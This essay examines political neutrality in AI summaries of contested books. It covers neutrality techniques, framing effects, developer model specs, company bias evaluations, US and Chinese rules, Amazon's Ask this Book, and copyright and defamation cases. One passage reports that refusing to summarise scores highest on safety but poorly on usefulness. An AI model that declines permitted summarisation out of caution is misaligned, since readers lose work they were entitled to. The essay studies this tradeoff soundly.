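Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality is impossible in theory and in practice. There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are also a political position. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone shares. Nobody can fully check whether an act was neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. In practice, people with opinions write the training text and rate the answers, and a model that was neutral on average could still give a particular user a biased answer.

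The philosopher John Rawls separated three meanings of neutrality, which *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes as impossible to satisfy together. For a summary, procedural neutrality would mean applying the same rules to every book, neutrality of aim would mean not trying to help either side, and neutrality of effect would mean that no side gained or lost from the summary. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible. A clear, accurate summary of a little-known book, for example, helps its author by telling more people about the argument.

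Word choice causes a similar problem. "Homework-free schools" and "a homework ban" describe the same policy, but one sounds more attractive than the other. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports tests in which ten models answered political questions phrased in one side's language or the other's. Swapping contested terms moved the models' positions by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The swaps reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for models whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed models. The models were giving opinions, not summarising, but a summariser also has to choose terms.

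One summary can be more neutral than another even if perfect neutrality has no clear definition. Two people may disagree about what a perfectly neutral account of the homework book would look like and still agree that a summary with the two best arguments for homework is closer to it than one with none. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore goes too far, at least for summaries, when it concludes that bias cannot have a clear definition because neutrality has none. Fisher and colleagues, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz, say that neutrality in general "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways to approximate it and rate each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. The table applies them to the homework book.

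| Technique | What a reader would get | Where Fisher and colleagues rate it poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No summary | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | Facts about homework, but not the author's argument | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | The author's case and the main opposing views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | A summary with a label describing its slant | Safety, fairness |
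| Uniform neutrality | Nearly the same summary whoever asks | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | A summary from a model that shares the reader's leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | A model whose maker describes its general slant | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models that differ from one another | Safety, clarity |

None of the eight approaches does well in every respect. *Embracing Contradiction* reports that Fisher and colleagues tested some of them on nine models and 7,314 political questions. Refusal scored 100% for safety but poorly for usefulness, while pluralism was fair but risked giving people too much to read.

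Uniform neutrality is the easiest to test because it doesn't require agreement about where the neutral point is. The paired test of claimed identities would measure it directly, but a model could pass by giving everyone the same slanted summary. Reflective neutrality fits poorly with the purpose of a summary, since two readers of the same book would be left with different ideas of what its author argued.

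### Three summaries, scored

Each of these invented summaries of the homework book has a strength that the others lack.

**Summary A:** "The author argues that homework in primary schools does nothing for learning and is 'theft of childhood'. In one city, 20 schools that dropped it did as well in tests a year later as 20 that kept it. Parents who want to follow their children's work could get a weekly letter."

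**Summary B:** "Based on 40 schools in one city, the author suggests that homework may do little for young children's test scores. They accept that larger studies elsewhere found small gains in arithmetic, but think a weekly letter would serve parents better."

**Summary C:** "The author argues that primary school homework does nothing for learning, citing 40 schools in one city, and would replace it with a weekly letter to parents. Larger studies from other countries, which the book does not mention, have proved that children need homework to succeed."

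| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the book | Good | Poor | Good |
| Balance, measured against the book | Good | Fair | Good |
| Balance, measured against the wider debate | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Calibration to the author's confidence | Good | Poor | Good |
| Calibration to the evidence | Fair | Good | Poor |

Summary A reports the book accurately, including its tone, and shows how narrow the evidence is. But it doesn't tell readers that larger studies suggest the opposite.

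Summary B is the most accurate about what researchers know about homework, but the least accurate about the book. The book's author never accepted that the larger studies found anything, and never wrote "may". The summary is an iron man, a stronger argument than the one the author made, though the author might like it. To people who had read only this summary, a reviewer who complained that the book ignores contrary research would seem not to have read the book.

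Summary C describes the book accurately and presents the objection separately, noting that the author doesn't discuss it. But the summary exaggerates the critics' case by presenting small gains in arithmetic as proof that children need homework to succeed. A checker that looked only at the claims attributed to the author would miss this.

Summary A would need only one more sentence: "Larger studies from other countries, which the book does not mention, found small gains in arithmetic."

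## How companies, authors and courts govern summaries

The company that trains a model has more control than anyone else over how it summarises a contested book, because the company decides what the model should do when asked for a summary. A government can still refuse to buy the model, and an author can sue over its answers.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document on how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It dropped most of its detailed rules on style but kept a strong default that models should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one "merely from what it thinks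 they want to hear", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

A model should therefore write a libertarian's summary of the compulsory voting book if a reader asks for one, but not just because the reader once mentioned being a libertarian. In the new edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI also tells models to use past conversations and memories to work out what people want, so a model has to separate a reader's interests from the reader's views. OpenAI's examples may not help much with that. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new ones have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases.

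OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbade models to steer users toward the models' own agenda, including by "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". On subjects with several sides, it required models to give the strongest arguments for each position and to divide their attention according to how widely accepted and well supported each one was, which is close to Wikipedia's rule of due weight. Mowshowitz finds the new edition similar in philosophy and practice, so the earlier wording is still a useful guide.

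OpenAI illustrated these rules with questions about a subject, such as whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The rules work less well for summaries of a book. An author who opposes homework may never have made the strongest argument against it, and a model that added that argument to a summary would misreport the book.

Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Under it, Claude gives balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, but a business that builds a product on Claude can turn this default off. The document's example is a service that openly provides one-sided material for debate practice. A campaign group that quietly built a slanted book guide would not fit that example, because the guide's readers would not know about the slant.

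The constitution also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose its answer as a policy for all of them. Anthropic applies this mainly to requests that could be dangerous, but it suits summaries too. People who ask about a book will include students, admirers and opponents, and if Claude's policy leaves out an objection, none of their summaries will include it.

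Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes training Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. OpenAI's earlier rule was to give each view attention in proportion to its support. The two rules have the same effect when both sides have similar support. When nearly all the evidence is on one side, equal depth could produce false balance, unless Anthropic means equal care rather than equal space.

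### How the companies test themselves

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe how the company measures the gap in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. They wrote 596 short conversations that test 225 of the Spec's rules. GPT-5 Thinking scored each model's answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a note on what would count as compliance. An answer passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

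GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, and GPT-5 Thinking, which also did the grading, 89%. This doesn't prove favouritism, and people checked the grading notes against sample answers, but other researchers have found that models are biased when they rate their own work. The test also has fewer than three conversations per rule, which is too few to show how well models follow the rule on objectivity. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the overall scores too seriously, because the scores don't account for how important or common each situation is.

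OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* had already described a test of political bias that used about 500 prompts, some neutral and some angry, on 100 topics. A model lost points for faults such as covering only one side, stating political opinions as its own, or echoing a user's charged language. One prompt, quoted in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, asked why "we" were funding "racist border militarization". OpenAI wanted a balanced answer that did not adopt the user's wording.

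GPT-5 did better than earlier models on OpenAI's test for political bias, and OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of such bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so that figure is weak evidence of how it handles a polemic. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that rate could still mean up to 250,000 biased answers. OpenAI left web search out of the test and began with American English. Assistants often rely on search to describe a recent book, so the test missed one possible source of slant.

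Anthropic published a different test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts (AI News, *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness*). The prompts in each pair approach the same topic from opposite political sides. One might ask for an essay defending a policy and the other for an essay attacking it. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally good. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66% (Fortune, 2025). Developers have since replaced all five models.

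Anthropic's own model did not come first, which makes the result more believable. The company released its prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test, and it had GPT-5 grade a sample. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude marked down some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearer or more persuasive, and it seemed to give such differences more weight than GPT-5 did. Gaps of two or three points between models could depend on which grader the researchers chose.

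Anthropic concedes that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports. A developer that tests its own model picks the definition, the prompts and the grader, and can train the model towards the same goals. Anthropic, for instance, had instructed Claude to use neutral terms and avoid unsolicited political opinions. A good score shows that these instructions worked on the kinds of question in the test. Neither company's bias test measured whether a summary matched its source.

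Researchers could adapt Anthropic's method by pairing books instead of prompts. They might ask, in the same words each time, for summaries of 20 books that support a policy and 20 that oppose it. If the model added outside criticism to 18 summaries in the first group and 6 in the second, it would be favouring the policy's opponents, even if each summary looked reasonable on its own. The evidence on the policy would have to be evenly divided, because otherwise one group of books might deserve more criticism.

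### Government demands for neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the US government to buy only "unbiased" and "truth-seeking" AI models. The order covers only federal agencies, but Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed* predicts that the changes companies make will also reach their public products.

The order defines truth-seeking as answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. Neutrality means that developers should not build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That exception matters for summaries, because a user who asks for a faithful summary of a partisan book is asking for its partisan judgments. But the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma,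 so it defines neutrality partly by naming one side's ideas as the problem.

In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. Agencies must also collect documents from each seller, such as its usage policy and a description of the model, and make sure users can report bad answers. A seller could meet these requirements without anyone checking a summary against the book.

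Other officials have treated a political judgement as a factual error. Earlier in July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a report that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that such answers could break consumer protection law. A ranking of presidents depends on the ranker's values, and an official who could punish a company for a ranking he called false might also punish it for accurately summarising a hostile biography.

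Since August 2023, China has required AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and to work to make their output accurate. These requirements can conflict, since an accurate summary of a book attacking the Communist Party would probably breach the first.

### Amazon's Ask this Book

Amazon added a chatbot called Ask this Book to some Kindle devices and its iOS app in December 2025. Readers can highlight a passage and ask for an explanation, or type their own question about a book they have bought or borrowed. The chatbot answers from that book alone, according to the Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers that objects to the feature.

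Using only the book avoids one fault of summaries from memory, which can replace the author's argument with the critics' version. But it also leaves the reader with no other source to judge the book by. The homework book ignores the larger studies, so someone who asks whether its evidence is good would get an answer that leaves them out.

Amazon describes the feature as "spoiler-free". Avoiding spoilers helps readers of novels, but if the software does so by holding back later chapters, it could mislead readers of a polemic. A reader in chapter 3 who asks about an objection might not learn that the author answers it in chapter 9.

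Authors and publishers cannot opt out of Amazon's "Ask This Book". Writem's *What's The Fuss Over Amazon's 'Ask This Book'?* adds that authors cannot review the answers or correct mistakes in them. Cader (2025), in *Amazon Has Constrained “Ask This Book”*, reported that Amazon had limited the feature within two weeks of launch, but the Guild continued to object. In October 2026 authors still could not switch it off, according to Entangled Text's *AI reading assistants are answering questions inside ebooks* (2026).

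Amazon told the Guild that the feature is "a natural language expansion of the search functionality" in its Kindle apps and needs no licence. It said the software uses the book's text only as a prompt, and does not keep it or train the model on it. It also argued that readers have looked up such questions online for years, and that answering them inside the book keeps people reading.

The Guild replies that, unlike a search, this feature writes analysis and summaries. It thinks Amazon may be creating a derivative work, a new work based on an existing one, which normally needs the copyright holder's permission. It wants Amazon to ask for permission and pay. The Guild has been helping to build a market for licensed book chatbots and fears that Amazon, which dominates e-book sales, will take over that market.

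Authors now lack a way to correct errors, and a licence could give them one. It could also let them press for flattering answers. Newspapers do not need an author's permission to review a book, and readers would trust reviews less if newspapers did.

### Why copyright protects wording and not arguments

Copyright protects an author's expression, including the wording and the original way the author selects and develops material, but not the ideas, facts or methods in a book. If a book argues for fining non-voters using evidence from three countries, anyone may write another that makes the same argument with the same evidence, as long as the expression is their own.

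In 1879, the US Supreme Court held that copyright in a book by Charles Selden explaining a bookkeeping system did not stop other people from using the system. Without this limit on copyright, the first person to publish an argument could prevent others from repeating, improving or answering it.

Ideas are harder to separate from expression in fiction, because plot and characters can count as expression if developed in enough detail. In 1993 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against the publisher of a guide to the television series *Twin Peaks*, partly because the guide retold the plot at length.

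Novelists including George R. R. Martin and David Baldacci similarly argue that ChatGPT's summaries of their books, and its outlines for sequels, infringe their copyright. On October 27, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein denied OpenAI's request to dismiss the claim. He relied on two ChatGPT outputs about Martin's books, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025).

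The authors have to prove that OpenAI copied their books and that the outputs are substantially similar to the parts that copyright protects. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Stein found that they had clearly alleged the copying. To assess similarity, he used the "more discerning observer" test, which tries to exclude ideas and other unprotected material from the comparison. In a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), Stein wrote that one summary "conveys the overall tone and feel of the original work" by repeating its plot, characters and themes.

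The ruling allows the claim to continue but does not establish that the summaries infringe copyright. Naraghi notes in *Courts Decline to Short-Circuit AI Copyright Claims* that the court considered similarity too dependent on the facts to settle so early. According to *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?*, published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, OpenAI can challenge the claim again before any trial. Stein also did not decide whether fair use, which permits some copying for purposes such as criticism and research, would excuse the summaries.

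Critics think the reasoning goes too far. In Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs*, the law professor Matthew Sag warns that it could make much of Wikipedia a copyright infringement, since its articles on novels also retell plots.

Judges have ruled differently on summaries of news. Stein had earlier found that AI summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the originals, according to Loeb & Loeb. In November 2025 another New York judge, Colleen McMahon, let a group of publishers pursue a claim against the AI company Cohere over summaries that allegedly followed the wording and organisation of their articles. A summary's legal risk seems to depend on how closely it follows the original.

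A contested nonfiction book consists largely of facts and arguments, so a short summary in new words is less likely to infringe copyright than a summary of a novel's plot. The risk rises if the summary borrows the author's phrases or closely follows the book's sequence of examples.

Copyright law does not require a summary to represent a book fairly. A summary of the homework book that invented a concession by the author, in entirely new wording, would probably raise no copyright problem, while an accurate summary that quoted the author at length might. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to paraphrase more, even though paraphrasing is how models lose qualifications and change an argument's meaning.

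Defamation law covers false statements only if they damage someone's reputation. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit from a link, and it falsely stated that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. The judge noted that ChatGPT had warned about errors and that the journalist had not believed the claim. She also found that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any damages. If a chatbot misreported an author's thesis, the author would usually have an even weaker case.

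### Measures that could help

Links to sources are the most common safeguard, but few readers click them, and they did not prevent shallow learning in Melumad and Yun's experiments. A link to the exact passage would save readers from searching a whole book, and showing the passage beside the claim would also save them a click. Nobody seems to have tested either approach with contested books. The references also have to be real, since Bednar found some to pages beyond the end of a book.

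Quotation preserves an author's certainty and tone, but models sometimes alter or invent quotes, as the European broadcasters found. Software can prevent the worst of these errors by rejecting any quotation that does not appear in the source. It would still accept a sentence in which the author was describing an opponent's view, so readers need to see the surrounding paragraph.

A label could show what a summary is based on, for example "written from the first 80,000 of 150,000 words", "written from three reviews" or "written from memory". The company's software already has this information, so the label would be easy to add. Readers could then see when a model is most likely to have guessed. The label would not show whether the model had used the text well, since models given whole novels still skipped chapters. No study seems to have tested such a label. A notice that says only that AI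 wrote the text gives readers less information, and in a test by Karell and colleagues it made no significant difference to recall.

No author could review every summary, because an LLM writes a new one for each request. An author could instead approve one list of the book's main claims, the conditions under which they hold and the replies to objections, and software could compare each summary with the list. This would only help keep summaries faithful to the book, because authors have little reason to list the evidence they ignored. Many contested books are also by people who have died and can't approve a list.

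Independent audits have the best record of finding faults, such as Gemini's sourcing problems and Edge softening some political articles more than others. The assistants did better in the BBC's second round of ratings than in its first, though the companies might have made the same improvements without an audit.

Auditing book summaries costs more, but an auditor could recruit people who have already read recent polemics, as Kim and colleagues did with novels. The readers should include supporters and opponents of each author, who will notice different omissions. The audit could also include the paired test of claimed identities. If the auditor chooses the books after a model's release, its developer cannot tune the model to them in advance.
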